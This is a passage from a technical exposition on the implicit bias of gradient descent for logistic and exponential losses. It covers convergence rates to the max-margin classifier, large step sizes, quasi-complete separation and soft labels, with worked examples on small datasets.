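Setting ε to zero does not by itself restore the spectral bias. For the single signed example with diagonal entries 2 and 1, the ratio of the solution's diagonal entries is 2 under the Frobenius norm and 1 under the spectral norm. With a cubic polynomial and ε = 0, Muon started from zero reaches a ratio of 1.57 when the polynomial is applied once per step and 1.22 when it is applied twice, so its direction lies between the two solutions. *From Spectral to Frobenius* shows that Muon with the cubic recovers the spectral margin if the number of applications grows logarithmically during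 training. For the usual fifth-degree polynomial, the guarantee also requires ε to vary with the gradient.

In *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026) keep the logistic loss but, instead of choosing a single w, average the predicted probabilities over all weight vectors, weighting each by a Gaussian prior and by how well it fits the data. On separable data, as the prior becomes wider, the predicted probability of a class approaches the fraction of separating directions that predict that class, with all directions counted equally. In dataset A, the separating directions fill the angles from −63.4 to 90 degrees. Those above −26.6 degrees classify the new input (1,2) as +1, so the predicted probability of +1 approaches 76%. Gradient descent also predicts +1, but its probability tends to 100% as w grows.

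## How long does the approach take?

With a small fixed step size, gradient descent lowers the loss quickly but turns w slowly. For almost all separable datasets, the loss after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. The length of w is about (log t)/γ, where γ is the largest value that the smallest normalised margin can take. The angle between w and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t. Some papers report 1 minus the cosine of this angle, which is about half the squared angle when the angle is small, so it shrinks like 1/log² t.

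In dataset A, the second weight settles at 0.462 while the first grows like log t, so the angle is roughly 0.462/log t radians. Gradient flow on the summed exponential loss, started at zero, gives these values:

| Quantity | Rate | t = 10^3 | t = 10^6 | t = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1/t | 10^(−3) | 10^(−6) | 10^(−12) |
| Length of w | log t | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Angle to the limit | 1/log t | 3.8° | 1.9° | 0.96° |
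| 1 − cosine | 1/log² t | 0.0022 | 0.00056 | 0.00014 |

Halving the angle takes the square of the training time. An angle of 0.1° would need t of about 10^115.

### Why the direction lags the loss

The 1/t rate for the loss has a short proof, which Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives for gradient flow on the average exponential loss. Let q_i be example i's share of the total loss, so that the gradient is −L Σ_i q_i z_i. If no signed example is longer than 1, the average Σ_i q_i z_i has length at most 1. Its length is also at least γ, because every z_i has a component of at least γ in the max-margin direction. Under gradient flow dL/dt = −|∇L|², which therefore lies between −L² and −γ²L². Integrating gives

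1/(1/L(0) + t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1/(1/L(0) + γ²t).

This argument holds whichever way w points. The loss falls because w gets longer, and each fixed increase in length multiplies the loss by a roughly constant factor. The angle depends on the ratio of the residual to the length, and the residual stays bounded but generally does not vanish. In dataset A, doubling the length from 6.9 to 13.8 divides the loss by a thousand and the angle by two. As Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, the decision boundary therefore keeps moving long after the training error has reached zero.

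Convergence is even slower on degenerate data. For the signed examples (1,0) and (1,1), the residual grows like log log t, and the angle to the max-margin direction is about 10° at t = 10^6 and 6.7° at t = 10^12.

The smallest normalised margin approaches γ at a rate of 1/log t in general. In dataset B, where γ is 0.894, it falls short of γ by 0.021 at t = 10^3, 0.010 at 10^6 and 0.005 at 10^12. In dataset A, the shortfall shrinks faster, at order 1/log² t, because the only support vector points in the max-margin direction and the shortfall is therefore 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and that direction.

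The error in direction also depends on the number of examples, n. For the exponential loss, Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved that this error is at most of order log n/log t, and that some datasets attain this rate. Repeated examples show where the log n comes from. If a dataset contains a hundred copies of one support vector, their combined pull balances that of the other support vectors only once the copies' margin exceeds the others' by log 100, about 4.6, and this offset becomes part of the residual.

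Nacson and colleagues showed that, under some technical conditions and with a fixed step size, no loss whose tail falls faster than any power of the margin gives a rate faster than 1/log t. With a lighter tail, such as e^(−m²), w grows only like the square root of log t. With a heavier tail, such as e^(−√m), w grows like log² t, but the differences between the support vectors' margins grow like log t, so their ratio to the size of w is still of order 1/log t.

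### Steps that offset the shrinking gradient

The gradient shrinks in proportion to the loss, so dividing it by the loss keeps the steps from fading. For the exponential loss, the normalised update is

w ← w + θ Σ_i q_i z_i,

where θ is the new step size. The length of w now grows in proportion to the sum of the θ's instead of logarithmically.

Ji and Telgarsky explain the effect through the shares q_i. Each update raises the margin of example j by θ z_j·(Σ_i q_i z_i). This multiplies the example's share by e to the minus that amount, and the shares are then rescaled to sum to 1. Examples that gain a lot of margin therefore count for less in the next update. This procedure is mirror descent, a known algorithm, applied to finding the shares that minimize the length of the average Σ_i q_i z_i. The shortest average has length γ and points in the max-margin direction, so the updates themselves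 turn towards that direction.

Several guarantees follow, all for separable data with feature vectors of length at most 1:

- With θ = 1/√(t+1) at step t and the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues bound the margin's shortfall by a constant times log t/√t.
- With θ = 1, Ji and Telgarsky improve this to order log n/t. Their margin result also covers the logistic loss, after an initial phase. They prove the same rate for the direction only for the exponential loss, and for data drawn from a continuous distribution.
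- Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, add momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward. The length of w then grows like t², and the shortfall is at most of order (log n)(log t)/t².

The difference is easy to check on Dataset A. In both of its signed examples, the first coordinate exceeds the second by 1, so after any number of normalised updates from zero, w_1 − w_2 equals the sum of the θ's. With θ = 1, the second weight settles at 0.68, and the angle after t steps is about 0.68/t radians.

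| Method on dataset A | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow at time t | 9.1° | 5.6° | 3.8° |
| Normalised, θ = 1/√(t+1) | 6.5° | 1.9° | 0.60° |
| Normalised, θ = 1 | 3.6° | 0.39° | 0.039° |
| Normalised with momentum | 1.6° | 0.029° | 0.0004° |

The first row makes ordinary gradient descent look faster than it is, because reaching time t takes about t/η steps. The normalised methods are fast because they take enormous steps. With θ = 1, the equivalent ordinary step size at step 100 is above 10^43. Ji and Telgarsky acknowledge that practitioners rarely use such step sizes and that it is unclear whether they would carry over to deep learning.

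Someone who wants only the max-margin classifier can also maximise the margin directly. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky found that the batch perceptron, a simple method that does this, beat earlier methods based on exponential-tailed losses on the handwritten digits 0 and 1, but did not beat their own momentum method. On the digits 3 and 5, which were not separable, the batch perceptron did poorly, while the loss-based methods still worked well.

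### Large constant steps

Soudry and colleagues' theorem assumes a step size small enough that the loss falls at every step. With a larger constant step size, an update can overshoot and raise the loss. Neural network training often runs in this regime, known as the edge of stability, where the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer stretches.

On separable data the logistic loss eventually calms down by itself. When no feature vector is longer than 1, the curvature of the average loss L is at most L, and it follows that the logarithm of L has curvature at most 1. One step of size η then satisfies

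log L(next w) − log L(w) ≤ −η|∇L(w)|² (1/L(w) − η/2).

The right-hand side is negative once L is below 2/η. The loss never rises after that, because each step leaves it below 2/η.

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability*, Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved that gradient descent still converges in direction to the max-margin classifier with any constant step size. The rates are the usual 1/t for the loss and 1/log t for the direction. The proof assumes that gradient descent starts from zero and that the support vectors span the data and have positive weights. The constants in the bounds can grow exponentially with the step size, so the theorem gives little information about the early part of a run with very large steps.

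With the exponential loss, gradient descent can diverge. Wu, Braverman and Lee take two examples, (γ,1) and (γ,−1), both labelled +1. Their max-margin direction is (1,0), so the second weight should shrink relative to the first. They prove that gradient descent on the summed exponential loss diverges if γ is below 1/4, the step size is at least 4, the first weight starts between 0 and 2, and the second starts at least 1 away from zero. The loss tends to infinity and the second weight changes sign at every step.

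With the exponential loss, γ = 0.2, a step size of 4 and a start at (0,1), the second weight goes from 1 to −8.4 and then to about 10,900, while the loss goes from 3.1 to about 2,700 and then to more than e^(10,000). Each overshoot makes the next one larger. With the logistic loss and the same settings, the second weight goes from 1 to −0.85 and then to 0.74, overshooting by less each time. The slope of the logistic loss is bounded, which limits how far one step can go.

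### How long the oscillations last

A large step size η helps only if the oscillations end early enough. In 2024 Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu showed that the oscillations end within a number of steps proportional to η, after which the loss falls roughly like 1/(ηt). If the number of steps T is fixed in advance, choosing η proportional to T therefore gives a final loss of about 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. Crawshaw and Liu later showed that with two features, the length of the oscillating phase has a bound that does not depend on η, and they conjectured the same for any number of features.

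Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability*, disproved the conjecture. For gradient descent from zero on the logistic loss, with n and the margin fixed and the margin small enough, the longest possible oscillating phase grows like

(log η)^k, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2,

as the constant step size η tends to infinity. With two examples or two features k is zero, which agrees with Crawshaw and Liu. With three of each, the phase can grow like log η.

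The extra time arises because an example with a large margin contributes almost nothing to the update, but updates driven by other examples can lower its margin until it contributes significantly again. Wen and colleagues build datasets in which this happens about log η times, and each further interacting example can add another factor of log η. In their simulation with three examples, the loss kept oscillating even after all three were correctly classified.

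This bound permits much larger steps than η proportional to T. When n and d are at least 3, Wen and colleagues choose η = exp(aT^(1/k)) for a small constant a and obtain a final loss of at most (C/T) exp(−aT^(1/k)). This is exponentially small in T for three examples, but the bound is much weaker for an overparameterized dataset of realistic size. With n = 1,002 and at least as many features, k is 1,000 and T^(1/k) is only about 1.01 after a million steps, so the exponential factor barely changes over any feasible run.

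Fast convergence doesn't require oscillations. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (Kale, Marion and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule of increasing step sizes, fixed in advance, that keeps the loss at each step at or below 1 divided by the next step size. The logistic loss then never rises, and after t steps it is at most of order t^(2/3) exp(−c t^(1/3)) for some constant c. The number of steps needn't be chosen beforehand, but the schedule requires knowing γ or a positive lower bound on it.

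There is also a bound for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example per step. The step size is 1 divided by that example's current loss, capped at 1/ε, where ε is the target average loss. The expected number of steps to reach this target is at most (2n/γ²) log²(4n/ε).

These two 2026 papers bound only the loss, which can tend to zero along any separating direction. If the loss is small, w must be long, since no margin can exceed |w| when the feature vectors have length at most 1. But proving a faster rate for the direction would also require a bound on the residual, which neither paper's loss theorem provides.

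### Rough alignment comes early

The 1/log t rate describes the last few degrees of w's turn, but the first part can be much quicker. Bao measures the error as δ = 1 − cosine and shows that, with small steps, w reaches any error above a certain threshold in a time of the form exp(exp(−δ)), with constants that depend on the data. The asymptotic rate corresponds to a time of the form exp(δ^(−1/2)), which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

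The threshold is never above 1 − γ. At best it is about 1 − √γ, when the average signed example has length close to 1 and points almost exactly in the max-margin direction. Both errors are coarse, since for γ = 0.1 the corresponding cosines, γ and √γ, give angles of 84° and 72°.

If training starts from zero, the cosine between w and the max-margin direction is at least γ from the first step onwards. This is because w is a sum of signed examples with positive coefficients. If the coefficients add up to c, the component of w in the max-margin direction is at least γc, and the length of w is at most c. Bao's result adds something for other starting points, including those more than 90° from the limit, and for cosines between γ and √γ.

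Bao's main analysis uses the exponential loss, and an extension gives an upper bound of the same form for gradient flow on the logistic loss. The matching lower bound, also doubly exponential, covers only the exponential loss. Both bounds for gradient descent require small steps, and Bao leaves open whether larger steps would align w sooner.

The constants inside the two exponentials make the upper bound very large. For example, with γ = 0.5, a start at 90°, and an average signed example whose component in the max-margin direction is 0.9, Bao's explicit formula gives an upper bound of about e^(10^20) on the time to come within 60°. The theorem therefore establishes the form of the dependence on δ, but the evidence that the approach is fast comes from the simulations.

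In those simulations, with 50 points in the plane, margins from 0.1 to 0.5 and a step size of about 0.001, gradient descent reached a cosine of √γ in 20 to 39 steps and a cosine of 0.999, or 2.6°, in 115 to 195. The weight vector w was still close to its tiny starting value by then, with a length of at most about 0.2, so the average exponential loss was still at least 0.8. At that stage all examples contribute almost equally to the gradient, and w points roughly along the average signed example. The alignment was therefore quick mostly because that average lies close to the max-margin direction in the simulated data. In datasets A and B, the average is 18° and 7° away from it.

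### What a finite run has reached

It is possible to check how close a run is to the max-margin classifier without knowing that classifier. Let m be the smallest normalised margin of the current w, and let M be the length of Σ_i q_i z_i for any non-negative shares q_i that sum to 1. Then the maximum margin γ satisfies m ≤ γ ≤ M. The max-margin direction is a weighted average of the z_i divided by γ, so its cosine with w is at least m/γ, and therefore at least m/M. For the logistic loss, the natural shares are the examples' slopes divided by their sum.

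On dataset A at t = 10^3, this check gives m = 0.9978 and M = 1.0006, which proves that the angle is at most 4.3°; the true angle is 3.8°. On dataset B at the same time, the true angle is 2.5°, but the check proves only that it is at most 12°, because the margin there lags further behind.

Rounding eventually stops the turn. Suppose a program stores the weights in single precision, about seven significant digits, and runs gradient descent on dataset A with the summed exponential loss and a step size of 0.1. After roughly two million steps, w_1 passes 12.25, and each update to w_1 is then less than half the gap between neighbouring representable numbers. Every later step rounds w_1 back to its old value, and the angle stays a little above 2° however long the program runs.

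## Why can the limiting classifier put training points exactly on the decision boundary?

A training point ends up on the limiting decision boundary when no classifier can give it a positive margin without giving some other training point a negative one. This cannot happen on separable data, where the max-margin classifier gives every example a positive margin and its support vectors lie on the margin line, not on the decision boundary. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, dropped the assumption that the data are separable. They proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss then follows a ray

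v + r·u, with r growing without limit,

where v is a finite vector and u is a direction of length 1. The examples whose labels conflict have score zero under u. Since r keeps growing, u is also the limit of w/|w|, so these examples lie on the limiting boundary.

### Dataset C

Dataset C has five examples in the plane. One is (1,0) with label +1. The other four are copies of (0,1), three with label +1 and one with label −1. The signed examples are therefore (1,0), three copies of (0,1) and one copy of (0,−1). No w separates them, because w_2 and −w_2 cannot both be positive.

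The summed logistic loss is

log(1 + e^(−w_1)) + 3 log(1 + e^(−w_2)) + log(1 + e^(w_2)),

which is a separate problem for each weight. The first term has no minimiser, and w_1 grows like log t. The other two terms have zero slope when

3/(1 + e^(w_2)) = e^(w_2)/(1 + e^(w_2)),

so e^(w_2) = 3 and w_2 = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. In the notation of the theorem, v = (0, ln 3) and u = (1,0). Gradient flow from zero gives these values:

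| t | w | Predicted probability of +1 at (0,1) | Score of (0,1) divided by the length of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2.18, 1.10) | 0.750 | 0.45 |
| 10^3 | (6.90, 1.10) | 0.750 | 0.16 |
| 10^6 | (13.82, 1.10) | 0.750 | 0.079 |
| 10^12 | (27.63, 1.10) | 0.750 | 0.040 |

The score of (0,1) converges to ln 3, and the predicted probability converges to 3/4, the share of positive labels at that point. Every late iterate thus predicts +1 there and labels four of the five examples correctly. The limiting direction (1,0) has a positive margin on only one example and makes no prediction on the other four. Dividing w by its length sends the finite, informative score at (0,1) to zero in the limit, so the limiting direction is the wrong object to use for questions about the training points themselves.

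It does matter for new inputs near the conflicting ones. The input (−0.1,1) has score −0.1w_1 + w_2, which is positive until w_1 reaches 10 ln 3, or about 11. Under gradient flow, this happens at t ≈ 59,000, and the predicted label is −1 from then on. The decision boundary passes over nearby inputs as it turns towards the line x_1 = 0, but it does not reach (0,1) in finite time.

### How a dataset splits in two

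Ji and Telgarsky construct the split greedily, going through the examples one at a time. They put example i in the separable part if some vector u_i gives it a positive margin and gives no example in the dataset a negative one. The other examples form the remainder. In dataset C, the first example goes in the separable part because the vector (1,0) meets this condition. A vector that gives a positive copy of (0,1) a positive margin must have a positive second weight, which gives the negative copy a negative margin, so all four copies stay in the remainder.

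The sum of all the vectors u_i gives every example in the separable part a positive margin and gives no example a negative one. Every remainder example has a margin of exactly zero under this sum, because an example with a positive margin would belong to the separable part. The sum therefore separates the separable part and is orthogonal to every remainder example. Among all vectors of length 1 with these two properties, u has the largest minimum margin on the separable part.

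Any vector that gives one remainder example a positive margin gives another a negative margin. Suppose instead that some vector s gave one remainder example a positive margin and none a negative margin. Then s plus a large multiple of u would give that example a positive margin and no example in the whole dataset a negative one, so the greedy procedure would have admitted that example. Going far in any direction within the span of the remainder therefore makes some margin very negative and the loss very large, so the loss on the remainder has a finite minimiser v in that span. Strict convexity makes v unique.

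Moving along u leaves the remainder's scores unchanged and sends the loss on the separable part to zero, so the infimum of the total loss equals the minimum loss on the remainder alone. In dataset C, the average logistic loss tends to 0.450.

The name "largest separable part" is slightly misleading. In dataset C, the four positive examples are separable by themselves, yet the separable part of the split has only one member. An example belongs to the separable part if some vector puts it strictly on its correct side without putting any other example in the dataset on the wrong side.

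Ji and Telgarsky illustrate the split with two discs of data points, one positive and one negative. When the discs are far apart, the data are separable and there is no remainder. When they overlap, every example is in the remainder and gradient descent converges to v. If the discs touch at the origin and a data point lies there, its score is zero under every w, so the loss can never fall below (log 2)/n. That point alone forms the remainder, v is zero, and u is the max-margin direction for all the other points. In another example, the remainder consists of points along the line between the discs, whose labels make v nonzero. These points don't change u because it was already orthogonal to that line.

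In general, the remainder influences u by ruling out directions. Suppose the first example in dataset C is (1,−5) instead of (1,0). By itself, this example would pull w towards (1,−5), but u must be orthogonal to (0,1), so u is still (1,0). The example's margin under v alone is −5 ln 3, about −5.5, so w classifies it correctly only once r exceeds about 5.5.

For feature vectors of length at most 1, a start at zero and step sizes that shrink like 1/√t, Ji and Telgarsky bound the squared distance between v and the component of w in the span of the remainder by a constant times (log t)²/√t. The squared error in direction is at most of order (log log t)/log t. This is weaker than the rate for separable data in the previous section, and they say it is unclear whether the better rate carries over. The better rate does hold in dataset C, where the angle to u is about (ln 3)/log t. No faster rate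 is possible when v is non-zero and r grows like log t, because v then tilts w by an angle of order 1/log t.

"Follows the ray" means that the component of w in the span of the remainder converges to v and that w converges in direction to u. However, w need not get arbitrarily close to the ray. For example, Dataset A has no remainder, so v = 0 and the ray consists of the multiples of (1,0), but gradient flow from zero stays 0.462 to one side of it. The conference version, *The implicit bias of gradient descent on nonseparable data* (2019), describes the result in the same terms.

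### A test for membership

The greedy definition asks about all possible vectors w. An equivalent test uses only the signed examples: example j is in the remainder exactly when there are weights c_i ≥ 0 with

Σ_i c_i z_i = 0 and c_j > 0.

Suppose there are non-negative weights c_i, with c_j > 0, such that Σ_i c_i z_i = 0. If w gives no example a negative margin, then Σ_i c_i (w·z_i) = 0 is a sum of non-negative terms, so each term is zero. Since c_j > 0, w·z_j = 0, so no such w can give example j a positive margin.

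For the converse, suppose no such weights exist. Then −z_j is not a non-negative combination of the signed examples, because if it were, adding z_j to both sides would give such weights. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, there is a vector w with w·z_i ≥ 0 for every i and w·z_j > 0, so example j belongs to the separable part.

Telgarsky (2011), in *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting*, had already found this set while studying methods such as AdaBoost, and named it the hard core. In boosting, the weights c_i reweight the training set so that every weak classifier does no better than guessing. Telgarsky proved that the hard core depends only on the signed examples and is the same for every strictly convex loss that decreases to zero as the margin grows, under mild smoothness conditions. These losses differ only in how they weight the examples within the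 hard core. The sizes of the loss's slopes at the minimiser are a valid choice of the weights c_i. In dataset C, the logistic slopes have size 1/4 on each of the three positive copies and 3/4 on the negative one, so their contributions to the gradient cancel.

Examples can conflict even when no input is repeated. Three signed examples of equal length at 120 degrees to each other sum to zero, so all three are in the remainder, even though for any two of them some w classifies both correctly.

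Linearly independent feature vectors make every labelling separable (see the first section), so they leave no remainder and no training point on the limiting boundary. A large number of parameters does not guarantee this. Adding 998 features that are zero on all five examples gives dataset C a thousand features, but gradient descent from zero follows the same path as before. Two identical inputs with opposite labels have signed examples x and −x in any number of dimensions, so adding dimensions cannot make them separable.

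Linear dependence is necessary for a remainder but not sufficient. For example, two copies of an input with the same label are linearly dependent, but they cause no conflict because the relation between them requires a negative weight.

The test also explains why part of w can stay finite on separable data. When the support vectors span the data and all have positive weights α_i in the max-margin classifier ŵ = Σ_i α_i z_i, removing each support vector's component along ŵ leaves pieces z̄_i that satisfy Σ_i α_i z̄_i = 0. These pieces behave like a remainder, because any direction orthogonal to ŵ that has a positive inner product with one of them has a negative inner product with another. Wu, Braverman and Lee use this to show that the component of w orthogonal to ŵ converges to a finite vector, the minimiser of a weighted exponential loss over the pieces. For gradient flow on the summed exponential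 loss in dataset B, the weights are equal and the minimiser has length 0.36, matching the w̃ found earlier.

### Quasi-complete separation

Statisticians have known such datasets for decades as quasi-completely separated, one of three cases that Albert and Anderson distinguished in 1984. Under complete separation, the data are linearly separable and the remainder of the split is empty. Under quasi-complete separation, the data are not linearly separable, but some w gives no example a negative margin and at least one a positive margin. The remainder is then a proper part of the data. Under overlap, no such w exists and the remainder is all of the data. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) restricts w to the span of the signed examples. This restriction matters in the overparameterized setting because a w orthogonal to all the data would otherwise rule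 out overlap automatically.

*Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) describes quasi-complete separation as the case where both a success and a failure lie on the separating hyperplane. When the features include a constant 1, this follows from the membership test, because the constant coordinate of Σ_i c_i z_i = 0 is Σ_i c_i y_i = 0, which is possible only if both labels occur in the remainder.

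Rusch and colleagues give a real case, from a survey about trips to Lake Somerville in Texas. They fit a logistic regression that predicts whether a person visited the lake from the cost of going there, the cost of going to another lake, and whether the person had paid Lake Somerville's annual user fee. Everyone who had paid the fee had also made the trip. The standard fitting routine in the statistics language R stopped after 15 iterations with these results:

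| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of Lake Somerville | −0.114 | 0.012 | below 10^(−15) |
| Cost of the other lake | 0.115 | 0.012 | below 10^(−15) |
| Paid the user fee | 15.98 | 603 | 0.98 |

The fee payers are the separable part, u is the fee coordinate, and everyone else is in the remainder. The limiting direction therefore puts everyone who did not pay the fee on the decision boundary, even though the fitted model uses the two costs to make sensible predictions for them.

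The coefficient of 15.98 only reflects when the routine stopped. The routine uses a form of Newton's method, which divides the slope of the loss by its curvature. In the exponential tail the two are equal, so each iteration adds about 1 to a diverging coefficient, and 15 iterations bring it to roughly 16. The standard error is enormous because it is computed from the inverse of the curvature, and the curvature is nearly zero when the coefficient is this large. An analyst who took the p-value of 0.98 to mean that the feature is uninformative would discard the one feature that predicts perfectly whenever it is present. Rusch and colleagues warn against this mistake.

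A common remedy is to drop the feature that causes the separation. Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019), in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, recommend withholding the separated observations instead. These observations contribute nothing to the loss in the limit, so fitting the rest alone gives the same estimates for the coefficients whose estimates are finite. Fitting the rest amounts to computing v. Correia and colleagues trace the justification to four works from 1979 to 1991 that reached it independently.

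*Likelihood Inference in Exponential Families and Directions of Recession* (2009) uses probability to derive the same reduced model. As the weights move indefinitely far in a direction that never lowers the likelihood, the predicted probability of the observed label approaches 1 for every example that direction separates. The limit is the original model conditioned on those labels. One such direction may not separate every separable example, so *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) describes repeating the procedure with another direction in the reduced model. Ji and Telgarsky's sum of the u_i separates all of these examples at once.

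None of these statistical methods needs to choose among the separating directions, because all the directions give the same limiting probabilities on the training data. Predictions on new inputs do depend on the direction, and the implicit bias of gradient descent selects u.

A single linear program can find the split:

maximise Σ_i t_i subject to w·z_i ≥ t_i and 0 ≤ t_i ≤ 1 for every i.

At the optimum, t_i is 1 for every example in the separable part and 0 for every example in the remainder, because w can be as long as necessary. In practice, a margin of exactly zero is hard to tell from a very small one, so the R package by Rusch and colleagues can do the computation with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals.

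Candès and Sur note that a mixture of the two parts, called quasi-complete separation, has probability zero when the features are Gaussian, so the data are either completely separated or they overlap. Yes-or-no features, categories and repeated inputs make quasi-complete separation common. In the fee example, one answer to one question was enough to produce it.

### Conflicting labels as a soft label

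Suppose an input occurs many times and a fraction p of its copies have the label +1. If its score is s, the average logistic loss over the copies is

p log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^s),

which is also the loss on a single example with the soft label p, a stated probability in place of a definite class. Its slope in s is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) − p, the predicted probability minus the soft label. The slope is zero at the target score

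s = log(p/(1 − p)).

For p = 3/4 this is ln 3, as in dataset C. The same calculation for the exponential loss, p e^(−s) + (1 − p)e^s, gives half the logistic target, which is (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.549 for dataset C. This score has to be doubled before it is used in the logistic formula for probabilities, which would otherwise give 63% instead of 75%.

The hinge loss on the four copies in dataset C is 3(1 − s) + (1 + s) = 4 − 2s for s between −1 and 1. Above 1, only the negative copy contributes, and the loss rises as 1 + s. The minimum is therefore at s = 1. It would be there for any p above one half, so the hinge score depends on which label is in the majority but not on the size of that majority.

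| Share of positive labels | Logistic target | Exponential target | Hinge target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 3/4 | 1.099 | 0.549 | 1 |
| 9/10 | 2.197 | 1.099 | 1 |
| 99/100 | 4.595 | 2.298 | 1 |

The first row describes a true boundary point. If dataset C had two positive and two negative copies of (0,1), the logistic and exponential losses would both have v = (0,0). If training started at zero, w_2 would stay at zero and the predicted probability at (0,1) would be one half at every step, so the point would be on the decision boundary throughout training as well as in the limit. The hinge loss on the four copies would be 4 for every score s from −1 to 1, so minimizing it would not determine the score within that range.

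If the remainder contains several different inputs, each with its own p_i, and these inputs are linearly independent, some w gives each input its target score. If they are linearly dependent, there may be no such w. In that case, the minimiser v satisfies only the weaker condition that the feature vectors sum to zero when each is multiplied by its number of copies and its error, which is the predicted probability minus the observed share. If one feature is the constant 1, the average predicted probability over the remainder still equals the share of positive labels there.

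A soft label can also come from the training data, for instance when annotators disagree about an image. A single example with p = 1/2 lies on the decision boundary at a finite optimum even if all the feature vectors are linearly independent. This is consistent with the earlier result about independence, because a soft label strictly between 0 and 1 stands for two signed examples, x and −x, which are always linearly dependent. If every label is soft, there is no separable part and w converges to a finite vector. A later section covers label smoothing, which softens all labels by the same amount.

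The same situation arises in language models, with many classes instead of two. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the same context can occur several times in the training text with different continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed gradient descent for a linear model with fixed vectors representing the contexts. Under a separability condition, the weights again have a finite part, corresponding to v, and a diverging part, corresponding to u. The finite part determines the difference between the scores of two tokens that both occur after a context, and this difference converges to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies after that context. The diverging part lies in the orthogonal subspace and grows in a direction that maximises a margin between the tokens that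 occur after a context and those that never do.

### A remainder limits the step size

On separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss works with any constant step size. This no longer holds when there is a remainder, because the loss then has a finite minimiser in some directions. Near a minimiser, gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature.

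In dataset C, the curvature of the summed loss in w_2 is 4 × (3/4) × (1/4) = 0.75 at the minimiser, so the critical step size is about 2.67. With a step size of 4, each step turns a small error in w_2 into one twice as large on the other side of the minimiser. Starting from zero, w_2 goes to 4.00, 0.29, 3.14 and −0.19 without settling, while w_1 keeps growing. After the fourth step, the predicted label at (0,1) is −1, although three of the four labels there are +1.

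A step size below the critical value guarantees convergence if gradient descent starts near the minimiser, but *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) shows that it does not guarantee convergence from every start. According to the summary of this result in *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design* (2026), gradient descent with two or more features can end in a stable cycle even at half the critical step size or less.

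Telgarsky found a related slowdown in boosting, which chooses each step size by a search along the current direction. Boosting takes on the order of log(1/ε) iterations to bring the loss within ε of its infimum if the data are separable or if all the examples are in the hard core. If the data are a mixture, the bound rises to order 1/ε, and with the logistic loss some datasets require that many iterations. Ever larger steps reduce the loss fastest on the separable part, but they can increase it on the hard core.

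### Points that almost coincide

A slight change to either input removes an exact conflict, but two nearly identical inputs with opposite labels still limit the margin. Let x have label +1 and x′ have label −1, at a distance δ from each other. For any w of length 1, the two margins add up to w·x − w·x′ = w·(x − x′), which is at most δ, so the smaller one is at most δ/2. The smallest normalised margin of the whole dataset is therefore also at most δ/2, whatever the other examples are and however many features there are. The bound γ ≤ M from the previous section gives the same cap, with a share of one half for each of the two examples.

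Suppose we add a third feature to dataset C that equals δ on the negative copy and zero everywhere else. The negative copy becomes (0,1,δ), and its signed example is (0,−1,−δ). No other example can cancel the −δ, so the remainder is empty and the data are separable for every δ > 0. The max-margin classifier is (1, 1, −2/δ). For δ = 0.01 it is (1, 1, −200), with a smallest normalised margin of 0.005, the largest value the cap allows.

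The limiting direction is the first axis at δ = 0, but for a small positive δ it points almost entirely along the third, a feature that is non-zero on one training example. This change has little effect on a run of moderate length. Gradient flow on the summed logistic loss first takes w_2 close to ln 3, as before, and the negative example stays on the wrong side while the third weight slowly grows. The gradient for that weight and the weight's effect on the score are both proportional to δ, so the example crosses the boundary only at about t = 2.6/δ², which is 26,000 for δ = 0.01. The predicted probability of +1 at (0,1) stays near 3/4 until well into that period. The boundary approaches its limit, which passes midway between (0,1,0) and (0,1,0.01), only much later.

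## Do the exponential loss and other decreasing losses lead to the same classifier?

On separable data, gradient descent leads to the max-margin classifier with the exponential loss, the logistic loss, and any other convex decreasing loss that shrinks fast enough at large margins. A loss with a heavier tail, such as one that behaves like 1/m for large margins m, generally leads to a different classifier, because examples far from the decision boundary keep a fixed share of the gradient.

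### Logistic and exponential weights

Gradient descent weights each example by the size of the loss's slope at the example's margin m. The weight is e^(−m) for the exponential loss and 1/(1 + e^m) for the logistic loss, so the exponential weight is (1 + e^(−m)) times the logistic weight.

| Margin | Exponential weight | Logistic weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 148.4 | 0.993 | 149.4 |
| −1 | 2.718 | 0.731 | 3.72 |
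| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.00674 | 0.00669 | 1.007 |

On separable data every margin eventually becomes large, so the ratio tends to 1 and the two losses share a limiting direction. If the support vectors span the data, as in dataset B, the residual also has the same limit under both losses. In dataset A they do not span the data, and the early steps affect the residual's limit. Under gradient flow from zero, the second weight converges to about 0.50 with the logistic loss and 0.46 with the exponential loss.

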